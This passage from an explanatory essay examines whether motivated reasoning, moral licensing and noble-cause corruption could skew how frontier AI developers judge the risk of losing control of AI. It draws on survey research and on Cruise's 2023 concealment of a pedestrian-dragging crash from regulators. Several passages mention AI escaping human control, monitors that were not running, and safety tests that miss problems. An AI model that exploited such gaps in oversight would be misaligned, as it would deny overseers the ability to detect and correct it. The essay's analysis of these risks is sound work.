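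Intelligence may not be much protection. Hutmacher and colleagues report that some studies link better scientific reasoning with less bias, while others find that able people use their skill to defend what they already think. Expecting to justify a judgment to others often helps. But in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Kunda cites, it helped only when people knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment. If the same holds for developers, one who learns only after the model is finished that they must defend a risk estimate would benefit less than one who knew from the start.

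### Why control risk leaves so much room

Forecasts of control risk have almost all the features that make it easy to fall into this bias. No AI has yet permanently escaped human control, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Official definitions of losing control also differ, and a developer who is free to choose can pick the more reassuring one.

The same facts can also support opposite readings. After the attack on Hugging Face, an optimist could point out that OpenAI's monitors would have given early warning, while a pessimist could point out that they were not running. Similarly, a model that passes a safety test may be safe, or the test may have missed a problem.

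In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On whether AI threatens human existence, they found that optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, which nobody can yet check, and seldom about present facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what the technology can do today. They differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones.

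Small adjustments can also add up. Suppose a disaster requires four things to happen:

1. Developers build a sufficiently capable system.
2. It pursues aims they did not intend.
3. Their safeguards fail to catch it.
4. Nobody can undo the damage.

If each of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Someone who wants to build the system might reasonably argue for 35 per cent at each step, which gives 1.5 per cent. Someone who wants to stop it might argue for 65 per cent, which gives 18 per cent. The final estimates differ by a factor of twelve, although neither person's estimate for any single step looks far-fetched. Experience would normally narrow such a gap, as it does for the athlete, but the decisive evidence about control may come too late to use.

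*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the AI industry. Among the reasons companies are racing towards superhuman AI agents, Bengio and colleagues write, motivated reasoning "may also be at play". They suggest that money, power or the wish to see oneself as doing good could blind people to the danger. They cite Kunda's review but offer no measurements of AI developers, so this is a hypothesis. The same bias could also affect Bengio and colleagues, who were arguing for a different kind of AI that they consider safer.

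### What surveys of experts show

Surveys can at least show whether people who see more benefit in AI also see less risk. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios, chosen at random from 71, for how likely, risky and useful they were. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

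| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.295 | −0.639 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. They thought AI was more likely to improve people's health and humans were less likely to lose control of it. In both groups, people who saw more benefit tended to see less risk, but this relation was much weaker among the experts. Squaring the correlations shows that differences in perceived benefit account for about 41 per cent of the variation in perceived risk among the public, but only 9 per cent among the experts. This is some evidence that people who know the field judge risk and benefit more independently.

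The study is weak evidence about frontier developers. The experts were academics, 77 of the 119 lived in Germany, and more than half did not call themselves experts when asked to rate their own knowledge. They rated the risk to themselves. Chance may also have contributed to the correlations, because someone who happened to get the more alarming scenarios would probably report both more risk and less benefit.

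Other surveys also find experts more hopeful than the public, but many experts are still pessimistic. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Among the public, 83 per cent thought AI's present effect on society was negative. Among the practitioners, 46 per cent agreed, and 51 per cent expected its future effect to be negative. Given a list of areas that included healthcare and research, a fifth of the practitioners could not name one in which AI did more good than harm. Loakman and Lin suggest that some practitioners with negative views stay in the field to steer it in a better direction, though they did not ask them about this. The sample was small and most of the practitioners were academics, but the results suggest that many people work on AI without believing that it does more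 good than harm.

### Who chooses to build AI

People who already think AI is safe are more likely to take a job building it, and people who become frightened are more likely to leave. This selection could produce a large gap in risk estimates without changing anyone's mind. So even a strong correlation between hope and low risk estimates among frontier developers would not show that hope had lowered the estimates.

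Suppose 1,000 researchers are considering jobs at frontier companies. Half put the chance of disaster at 2 per cent and half at 20 per cent, so the average is 11 per cent. If 80 per cent of the less worried half and 20 per cent of the more worried half take the jobs, the companies employ 400 people whose estimate is 2 per cent and 100 whose estimate is 20 per cent. The average estimate is 5.6 per cent inside the companies and 16.4 per cent among those who stayed out. None of the 1,000 has changed their estimate, though an observer might conclude from the gap that working on AI makes people complacent.

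Experts may instead see less risk because they understand the technology better, in which case their lower estimate is more accurate. Or a cheerful temperament, which may be common among company founders, could make someone expect both larger benefits and smaller dangers.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe a similar problem throughout research on motivated reasoning. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so a biased judgment may come from the wish or from the earlier belief. Some psychologists have tried to separate the two by measuring wishes and beliefs before asking people to assess a new study, and found that both affected the assessment. Neither Brauner and colleagues nor Loakman and Lin followed anyone over time. Researchers could do this by recording AI developers' risk estimates before they join a company and again some years later, along with the estimates of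 people who turned the job down or left. They could also give developers the Oregon texts, rewritten to describe a new model.

The remedy depends on the cause. If hope distorts the estimates of people who already work at a company, better estimation procedures might help. If the company mainly attracts people who were never worried, it would have to seek out the views of those who declined to join. In the example above, the staff's average estimate would be about half that of the whole group even if every employee were honest and careful.

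### Developers who expect disaster and continue

Some developers do not think the risk is low. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, has publicly given a very high estimate of the danger and still works there. The company still trains frontier models, although Amodei, who runs it, has published his fears about swarms of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence, possibly including human extinction, above 10 per cent.

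Underestimating p cannot fully explain why these people go ahead. They must expect an enormous benefit, accept an unusually large risk, or believe that stopping would not make anyone safer. Bostrom's calculation shows how someone could go ahead while understanding the risk.

A high estimate may still be too low, however. A developer who says 20 per cent might have said 40 without a stake in the work. The figure may also refer to AI in general, while the developer's decision depends on how much danger their own project adds. Someone can say publicly that AI has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster and privately assume that their own careful team adds almost nothing to that risk. Hope could distort this assumption without changing the public estimate.

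## Whether good deeds license later risks

A developer may believe that their team adds little to the danger because it has spent years on safety work. That work could make the belief true, but it could also make the developer more willing to take risks, regardless of how safe the system is. The second effect would be an example of moral licensing, which means behaving less morally after a good deed than one would have without it. If developers are prone to moral licensing, a company that has published safety research or delayed a launch might later accept a control risk it would otherwise have refused.

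### The original experiments

Monin and Miller devised the standard test in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In their first experiment, participants who had the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing than others to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In the second, some participants could first choose a woman or an African American for a job that suited anyone. They were then more likely to reject a member of the same group for a job that seemed to suit a man or a white person.

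Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues point out in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024) that participants could have made the second choice to protect the applicant, because the workplace in the scenario seemed hostile to women or black employees.

In most later experiments, researchers randomly assign some people to do, remember or imagine a good deed and give the rest a neutral task. Everyone then gets a chance to cheat, give to charity or make some other moral choice. If the good-deed group behaves worse on average, the researchers count the difference as licensing.

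### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations. According to the first, a good deed earns moral credits that offset a later lapse. The person knows the lapse is wrong but feels they can commit it and still be a good person. According to the second, a good deed provides moral credentials, which change how the person interprets the later act. For example, someone who has just rejected sexist statements can prefer a man for a job and sincerely see no sexism in that preference.

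Suppose a frontier developer is tempted to skip a safety test. With moral credits, the developer thinks, "We ought to run it, but we've done so much for safety that we can let this one go." With moral credentials, the developer thinks, "People as careful as we are would never skip a test that mattered." Credits would shrink the safety margin, k, while credentials would lower the developer's estimate of p or make the test seem unnecessary. Both rely on past good deeds, whereas someone who breaks a rule for a good cause appeals to a future benefit.

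The two explanations also predict licensing in different situations. If good deeds act as credentials, they license a later act only if it is of the same kind and ambiguous. If they act as credits, they can also license a different kind of act, such as cheating in a game after buying green products. But people would avoid a blatant wrong of the same kind as their good deed, because it would make them look like hypocrites.

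### The average effect

Researchers usually express the strength of licensing as a standardised difference, called d, or g when they correct it for small samples:

d = (average of the good-deed group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

Here a higher score means worse behaviour, and the standard deviation measures how much people within a group typically differ. A d of 0 means the good deed made no difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.31 means a randomly chosen person from the good-deed group behaves worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 59 per cent of the time, instead of 50.

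In 2015, Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average licensing effect of 0.31. An effect this size would be hard to notice in one person, but it could matter over thousands of decisions. However, journals prefer positive results, and researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, so an average of the available studies can be too high.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this in two ways, using 76 results with an uncorrected average effect of 0.27. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if those with weak results are missing, the remaining small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. The first method fits a line through this pattern and extends it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The estimate was −0.05, which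 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The second method estimates how likely researchers are to report a non-significant result, then finds the true effect that would best explain the reported results. It gave an effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought that the first figure might be too low and the second too high. Licensing could therefore be weak or absent on average, and the estimate depends on the choice of method as well as the data.

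### Failed and weaker replications

New experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can use larger samples and commit to publishing whatever they find. When many laboratories jointly repeated Monin and Miller's design with more than 3,000 people, they found licensing, but with an effect size of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. FORRT's *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists a 2024 replication by Xiao and colleagues as failed.

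Another well-known experiment replicated less well. In it, people who wrote a story about themselves using flattering words such as "generous" then pledged less money to charity than people who used neutral words. The original groups had only 14 to 17 people each. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes repetitions with 105, 150 and 940 people, none of which found licensing. Combining them with the original studies gave an average effect of 0.07, again indistinguishable from zero. Around half of the participants had not written about themselves as instructed, but licensing did not appear when they were excluded either.

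Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, picked studies to repeat at random from the literature, which dealt with the possible objection that sceptics choose weak ones. Each of 22 doctoral students repeated one study, and a second student checked the work. The team generally aimed for samples two and a half times the original size. The final comparison covered 25 findings.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
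|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| The opposite: more good behaviour | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The original studies were mostly too small. The typical one had a 59 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and an 11 per cent chance of detecting the effect the replication found. But the students ran all their replications online, so they could not test whether licensing depends on other people being in the room.

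### When other people are watching

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, suggests that moral licensing, in which people behave worse after a good deed, depends on whether anyone is watching. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 for participants who were observed and −0.01 for those who were not.

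| Evidence | Effect size | How often someone from the good-deed group behaves worse than someone from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller, original | 0.87 | 73% |
| The same design with more than 3,000 people | 0.15 | 54% |
| Blanken and colleagues, 91 studies | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott, first correction | −0.05 | 49% |
| Kuper and Bott, second correction | 0.18 | 55% |
| Rotella and colleagues, with an audience | 0.51 | 64% |
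| Rotella and colleagues, without an audience | −0.01 | 50% |

If licensing depends on an audience, the main motive is probably reputation. Someone who has already impressed other people can behave a little worse and still look good to them. Someone alone at a screen has nobody to impress, which would explain why so many online replications failed.

The figure of 0.51 is uncertain, however. It comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and the plausible range runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also compared experiments that other researchers had designed for other purposes, rather than randomly assigning participants to have an audience, so the experiments may have differed in other ways. The result without an audience comes from far more data, but Rotella and colleagues call the evidence about self-image inconclusive because few of the experiments were designed to test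 it.

One early finding points the other way. In Monin and Miller's third experiment, people who had shown they were unprejudiced were more willing to express a politically incorrect opinion, even to an audience that did not know about their good behaviour, so reputation cannot explain the effect. But Kuper and Bott's dataset lists only 21 participants for this experiment, so it is weak evidence.

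### Why a good reputation makes lapses cheaper

Hong, Tirole and Zhang, in *Moral Licensing*, describe how reputation could produce licensing without any feeling of having earned a lapse. In their model, people differ in how much they care about others, v. Acting well costs c, and μ is how much people care about their reputation. They act well if v is above a threshold:

v* = c − μ × Δ

where Δ is how much better others think of someone who acts well than of someone who does not. Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, c is 0.6 and μ is 0.4. If everyone sees every choice, Δ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, so 60 per cent of people act well.

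In this version of the model, half of each person's choices are public, and only a few people, who also know the person's public record, see the rest. Someone who acts well in public has already shown that they care about others to some degree, so behaving selfishly in front of the smaller audience does less harm to their reputation. With these numbers, the model predicts that 69 per cent of people act well in public but only 54 per cent do so in private, because some good behaviour shifts to where more people can see it.

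Hong and colleagues tested the model in a laboratory. Donors decided how much to give through a charity. Observers saw some or all of these decisions and rated the donors' generosity, and the ratings affected the donors' pay. As the model predicted, donors gave more when all the observers could see and less when only some could. The experiment shows that people respond to reputation this way when it earns them money, though the researchers designed it to make that incentive unusually clear.

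A frontier developer also makes some decisions in public, such as launching a product, and others in front of a few colleagues, such as setting up an internal test. The missing safeguards in OpenAI's July tests match the model's prediction, but the purpose of the tests explains them more simply. No evidence suggests that the company's public reputation made anyone careless.

### Charity at work

Most licensing experiments involve small choices by people who know they are in a study. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, instead hired online workers for what looked like an ordinary job transcribing text from images. They paid part of the wages in advance, so a worker could take the money and do nothing, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. Some workers learned that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes.

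List and Momeni report in the published version of their paper, with more than 1,500 workers, that the employer's charity increased the number of workers who shirked by 24 per cent. In an earlier version, with more than 3,000 workers, the increase was 20 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 50 workers in every 1,000 would have shirked without the charity, a 24 per cent rise would bring the number to 62.

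Cheating rose most, by 30 per cent, when the employer's message said it was donating on behalf of the workers, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, which describes the earlier version. In a further experiment, the employer diverted part of the workers' wages to charity. Cheating rose by 25 per cent when the employer diverted 5 per cent of the wage, and by 53 per cent when it diverted 29 per cent. Some of those workers may have cheated because they resented the pay cut.

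Burbano and Chiles (2018) found the opposite in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*. They hired online workers to make market research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls the workers had made. Workers who heard about the employer's good works made 0.65 fewer false reports, out of five calls, than those who did not. Signing an honour code had about as large an effect, but neither made workers less likely to claim unearned bonuses. In a separate survey, employees thought they would feel worse about lying to an employer that did good.

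The difference may depend on whose good deed it was. Burbano and Chiles point out that the main results in an earlier version of List and Momeni's paper were statistically significant only when the donation was made on the workers' behalf. People may feel free to misbehave after a good deed that feels like their own, but feel an obligation to an employer who does good. Staff who join an AI company for its mission probably see its good works as partly theirs, which would make them more like List and Momeni's workers. But those workers were cheating their employer, whereas a developer who accepts a control risk may believe it will benefit the employer and the mission.

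List and Momeni's result also fits poorly with the reputation explanation. Their workers were online and unobserved, and Rotella and colleagues found little or no licensing when nobody was watching. Private licensing may therefore occur in some real jobs, even though it has mostly not appeared in experiments.

### When good deeds lead to more

Moral consistency is the opposite pattern, in which one good deed leads to another. In a study that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood. A common explanation is that people learn who they are from what they do, so after helping once, they see themselves as helpful and want to live up to that image.

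Ferguson and colleagues pooled 217 results from 31,242 people and found an average effect of 0.04, or practically nothing. That average combines two opposing patterns. Consistency appeared reliably only when researchers asked for a small good deed and then a larger one, as with the blood drive. The effect was −0.44, where a minus sign means better behaviour. Licensing appeared only when people later had an opportunity to do something bad, such as cheating. That effect was 0.25, but correcting for missing studies reduced it to −0.04.

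The results did not match either explanation of licensing. People behaved slightly better after a good deed where credentials should have licensed bad behaviour, and there was no clear effect where credits should have done so. Licensing appeared for bad acts of the same kind as the good deed, where fear of looking hypocritical should have prevented it. Ambiguity is hard to judge from outside, and when Ferguson and colleagues classified it differently, all these effects were close to zero. Nobody can yet use either theory to predict reliably who will behave worse after a good deed, or when.

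Developers who have given years to safety might be more likely to act consistently with that work, since it is demanding and often central to how they see themselves. On average, good deeds that people actually performed led to better behaviour and imagined ones led to worse, but this difference disappeared once Ferguson and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. The blood drive is also an imperfect comparison, because agreeing to a larger good deed is different from giving up a project one badly wants to finish.

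### A safety record as a licence

No published study appears to have tested moral licensing on AI developers. Participants in existing studies were mostly students and online workers making low-stakes choices, so applying the results to a company that might lose control of an AI system is a large extrapolation. Even in the groups studied, there is little support for the idea that safety work eases a developer's own conscience. The evidence is more consistent with the idea that a public safety record makes other people more tolerant of the developer.

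That tolerance can be reasonable, because what outsiders already believe about a company should affect how they judge the same act. Suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance that one AI company is careful and a 50 per cent chance that another is. Both skip a safety test. A careful company would do this 10 per cent of the time, for a good reason, and a careless one 50 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the outsiders should now put the chance that the first company is careful at 64 per cent, and the second at 17 per cent.

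A good record protects a company much less if the lapse is blatant. If a careful company would skip the test only once in 200 times, the estimate for the first company should fall from 90 per cent to 8 per cent. Ferguson and colleagues describe research in which people condemned others' blatant wrongs as hypocritical when they contradicted an earlier good deed, but were more lenient when the wrong was ambiguous or of a different kind. Many decisions about control risk are ambiguous because outsiders seldom know which tests a company needed to run.

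Companies could also build such a record on purpose. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that people who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show they were not racist. A developer planning a risky launch could similarly publish safety research beforehand. Honest companies also publish safety research, some hoping to start what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", so publication alone is weak evidence of motive.

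Safety work also differs from the good deeds in most of these experiments because it can reduce the danger itself. A company with better monitoring can sensibly run a test that would be reckless without it. Licensing is worrying when the safety work doesn't address the risk being taken, for example if a company's filters against bioweapon requests made people relax about its poorly monitored agents.

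Researchers could test this by asking AI developers to decide whether a fictional system is safe enough to launch. Half would first describe their own safety work on an unrelated problem, and half would describe a neutral task. Within each group, some would decide alone and others in front of colleagues. If describing the safety work made developers more willing to launch only when colleagues were present, reputation would be the more likely cause. If the effect was the same when they decided alone, the private explanation would be worth reconsidering.

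## Breaking rules for a good cause

A developer with no safety record to rely on may still hide a failed test or mislead a regulator if they believe lives depend on the launch. Criminologists call this noble-cause corruption, which means breaking rules or deceiving others because one believes a good end requires it. They developed the idea to explain police officers who lie in court or plant evidence to convict people they are sure are guilty.

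### The Dirty Harry problem

In the 1971 film *Dirty Harry*, a killer kidnaps a girl and claims to have buried her with only a few hours of air. Inspector Harry Callahan shoots him in the leg, then stands on the wound to make him say where she is. Klockars (1980), in *The Dirty Harry Problem*, used the film to describe a dilemma that real officers face. It arises when four things are true:

1. The end is urgent and unquestionably good.
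2. The means is dirty, such as torture or lying under oath.
3. The dirty means will work.
4. Nothing else will.

Klockars argues that an officer in this position does wrong whatever they choose. Torture wrongs the suspect, but walking away or trying something too mild to work abandons the victim. He thinks the greater danger comes from officers who believe they have found an innocent way out. They may stop caring, become cynical, or start using dirty means too readily and too crudely. He proposes punishing officers who use such means, and any agency that endorses them, even when the end was good.

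The girl in the film is already dead when the police find her, so the torture could not have saved her. An officer has to act on what they believe about the four conditions, and they may be wrong about any of them. The audience has also watched the killer commit his crimes, which removes the doubt about guilt that real officers usually have.

### From emergency to habit

Crank and Caldero (2000) turned Klockars's dilemma into an account of police culture in *Police Ethics*. In a later edition, Caldero and Crank (2004) define the noble cause as a commitment to "doing something about bad people". It becomes corrupt when officers break the law to serve their own moral values, and this can happen to whole departments as well as individuals. The process can begin with sympathy. eCampusOntario's *Noble Cause Corruption*, a textbook chapter based on their work, describes officers who remember victims'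 suffering so vividly that they come to care only about the result.

Researchers have measured these attitudes more often than the conduct. In a national survey of 925 American officers published in 2000, the criminologist David Weisburd and colleagues found that about 43 per cent agreed that always following the rules was incompatible with getting the job done. Crank, Flaherty and Giacomazzi (2007), in *The Noble Cause*, gave deputies in a sheriff's office in the western United States twelve statements about the noble cause. The answers fell into three groups, which suggests that the noble cause is more than one attitude. The researchers found no link between these attitudes and crime. Because the study surveyed deputies' opinions in only one office, it can't show whether the most committed deputies break more rules.

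Unlike moral licensing, noble-cause corruption doesn't require an earlier good deed, so even a new company can fall into it. It differs from greed because the benefit is meant for other people. An officer who steals a dealer's money is greedy, but one who plants drugs on a violent dealer may gain nothing. In practice the motives mix, since the officer who plants drugs may be promoted for the arrest, and a developer's shares may rise if it launches a life-saving model early.

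Concealing evidence also does a different kind of damage from wishful thinking. When a developer underestimates the chance of disaster, a colleague or regulator with the same evidence can correct the mistake, but not if the developer has hidden that evidence from them.

### Moral disengagement

People who break rules for a cause usually still think of themselves as honest. The psychologist Albert Bandura explained this with the idea of moral disengagement, in which people describe their conduct in ways that make their own moral standards seem not to apply. The table gives invented examples of the forms most relevant here.

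| Way of disengaging | Officer who lies in court | Developer who hides a failed safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "He would have hurt someone else." | "Every week of delay costs lives." |
| Favourable comparison | "What he did is far worse than a lie." | "Our rivals don't even run this test." |
| Shifted responsibility | "The defence could have checked." | "The regulator never asked." |

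The statements in the last column might all be true. Delay can lead to deaths, and some rivals may well be careless. But a developer can believe them all without having considered whether it is acceptable to deceive the regulator.

Moral disengagement is modestly linked to bad behaviour. In 2014, Gianluca Gini and colleagues combined studies of 17,776 children and teenagers and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. Some of the children may have justified their aggression only afterwards. Research on torture is closer to Klockars's problem. Miller and Perez (2019) describe studies in which people supported torture more if they thought it worked, especially when it might save someone they loved.

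### Moral conviction and fair procedure

Safety rules are procedures, and people who are sure of the right outcome may care little about procedure. Skitka and Houston (2001) tested this in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, using newspaper accounts of a murder trial. They varied the verdict, the fairness of the investigation and trial, and what readers knew about the defendant's guilt. Readers who believed the defendant was guilty thought an acquittal was unfair, even when the court had acted properly.

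In a second experiment, the defendant was either executed after a trial or killed by a vigilante. Readers who thought the defendant was guilty judged the two deaths equally fair, and those who thought the defendant was innocent judged them equally unfair. Whether there was a trial affected readers' judgments of fairness only when guilt was unclear.

Such convictions may affect conduct as well as opinion. In an experiment from Mullen and Nadler's *Moral spillovers*, people read about a trial whose outcome supported or violated their moral convictions. Those who read about a violation were more likely to keep a pen they had borrowed. Keeping the pen did nothing for their cause, so anger is a better explanation than a wish to serve it.

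Other psychologists, Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler, reanalysed some of the data in 2008 and argued that fair procedure still mattered to people with strong convictions. Skitka and Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns* (2008) that views of the procedure formed before the decision had little or no effect on how people judged that decision. Views formed beforehand are better evidence, because someone who hates a verdict may afterwards decide that the trial was unfair. Skitka and Mullen accepted that these earlier views sometimes predicted what people later thought of the procedure itself.

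If developers resemble Skitka and Houston's readers, a developer who is certain that a model will cure cancer might see a safety review as an obstacle with no value of its own. A recent review, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, adds that moral convictions resist cost-benefit analysis, so such a developer might never compare the benefit with the expected loss. But none of this research involved engineers, and most of it asked people to judge other people's actions.

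Conviction can also make people more honest. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* describes evidence that strong moral convictions are hard for other people to change, which would help an employee keep objecting to a cover-up that everyone else accepts. Choi (2025), in *Hero or Victim*, studied people whose work harms some people for the good of society. Those who saw themselves as heroes were more open about their work and more supportive of compensating the people they had harmed.

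### Lying for an employer or a partner

Organisational psychologists use the broader term "unethical pro-organisational behaviour" for breaking moral or legal standards to help one's employer. Elizabeth Umphress and colleagues (2010) measured it by asking employees whether they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things mainly if they also believed strongly in returning favours. Their answers are an uncertain guide to what they would actually do.

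In a 2015 laboratory game, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people roll dice in private and paid both partners when they reported the same number. Honest pairs would match about 17 per cent of the time, but these pairs reported matches in about 82 per cent of rounds. Both partners profited, so the lies were partly selfish.

In 2021, Margarita Leib and colleagues pooled 123 results from joint tasks of this kind, with 10,923 participants. People lied more when they could earn more and when their lies harmed no outsider. The second finding is mildly reassuring, because hiding a control risk endangers outsiders. It is less reassuring if developers don't see those outsiders as potential victims, and a developer who expects the model to cure people may think of them mainly as future patients.

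### Cruise after the October 2023 crash

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, was on a mission to save lives when it had to explain a serious accident. *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024) quotes a former employee who said that chief executive Kyle Vogt talked about road deaths at almost every company meeting. *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized* (Posky) reports that the company advertised in the *New York Times* that "humans are terrible drivers" and that its own cars were "designed to save lives". RAND's forecasts of the lives such cars could save made the claim plausible.

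On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to study the crash thought that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have stopped to investigate before driving on.

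Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what happened next and published the findings (Cruise, 2024). Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the other driver, who had fled. Senior staff spent the night trying to correct these reports. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again after the impact. By the time the company briefed officials later that day, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. The table shows what each group of outsiders learned from Cruise.

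| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on 3 October | When Cruise gave them the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip without the dragging, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | It refused to |
| Federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA) | A video that cut out, with no mention of the dragging | That afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video with glitches | 13 October |
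| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, which led them to ask about the dragging | They watched it at the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | An offer to show the video, which it declined, according to Cruise | 19 October |

Cruise staff called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" at the meeting before the NHTSA briefing, according to notes from that meeting. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer the regulators' questions. When an engineer's home internet connection failed, the regulators had nothing to ask about, and nobody at Cruise told them about the movement.

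It is harder to blame a bad connection for the omissions in Cruise's written reports. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, filed that afternoon, left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it did not know about the dragging, and none of the reviewers added it. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward only in the third report, in November, after General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

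### Culture and intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The firm concluded that Cruise staff had badly misunderstood their obligations to the government and the public. It did not find that they had set out to mislead regulators, mainly because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials. It did find some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the Department of Motor Vehicles seemed not to have noticed the dragging.

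The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, which is a reason for caution about its conclusion on intent, though it did criticize the company's leaders sharply.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. In November 2024 the company went further than its lawyers had and admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. In exchange, the government deferred prosecution for three years and could revive the charge if Cruise broke the agreement.

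The admission is stronger evidence about the company's written report than the law firm's finding. It does not establish what happened in the meetings, where the failed video is still a believable explanation. A company may also sign such an agreement to avoid a trial, and the announcement does not identify any individual who intended to deceive.

### Whether the mission was the cause

Some of the conduct at Cruise looks like moral disengagement. When safety staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until engineers had a fix, Vogt and the chief operating officer said no, citing the cars' overall safety record. That is a favourable comparison, although it could also have been a sound judgment about the data. One senior employee defended the NHTSA briefing by saying that the regulators could have asked questions, which shifts responsibility to the regulators.

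The evidence that the mission caused any of this is thin. In messages that Quinn Emanuel quotes from the first night, senior staff complained that they were "under siege" and "drowning" in bad coverage, but did not mention road deaths. Cruise also had strong commercial reasons to protect its image. Mathews reports that it aimed for $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, and General Motors had put more than $10 billion into it. As at Theranos, the blood-testing company, a mission to save lives and a need to keep investors happy both gave the company reason to hide bad news.

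The engineer and writer Dan Luu offers a simpler explanation in his notes on the investigation. He thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been, and that its conduct looks shocking only by the standards of industries such as aviation. If he is right, Cruise's staff were following normal practice in the technology industry, and a noble cause isn't needed to explain what they did.

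Waymo also promoted driverless cars as a way to make roads safer. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) describes Waymo as moving cautiously while Cruise rushed to expand. Believing in safer roads was therefore not enough to produce Cruise's behaviour. The belief may still have contributed, for instance by making critics look like obstacles to saving lives. Messages in which staff argued that telling regulators everything would delay the cars and lead to more deaths would be much stronger evidence that it did.

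### When breaking a rule is right

Few people think rules always come first. A doctor who gives a dying patient an unapproved drug, with the patient's consent and a full record, may be breaking the law and doing the right thing. Many of the civil-rights protesters people now admire broke laws too. A developer could argue that a safety rule written for weaker models is holding back a cure, and that obeying it would be cowardly.

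That argument succeeds only if all four of Klockars's conditions are true and the developer has good evidence for each. The fourth is usually the hardest to meet. A frontier developer has lawyers, money and access to ministers, so it can ask for an exemption, publish its evidence or challenge the rule in court. Even if those routes are slow, the developer has to show that the time saved by breaking the rule is worth more than the protection lost. The public, unlike the doctor's patient, has not agreed to the risk.

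Being sure is not enough, because people who are wrong can feel just as sure. Suppose that 100 developers are each certain that breaking a safety rule will save lives. Those who are right save 1,000 lives each, and those who are wrong cost 10,000. If 80 of them are right, they save 80,000 lives between them, but the other 20 cost 200,000. With these invented figures, at least 91 per cent would have to be right before it made sense to let developers break the rule whenever they felt certain:

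10,000 / (10,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.91

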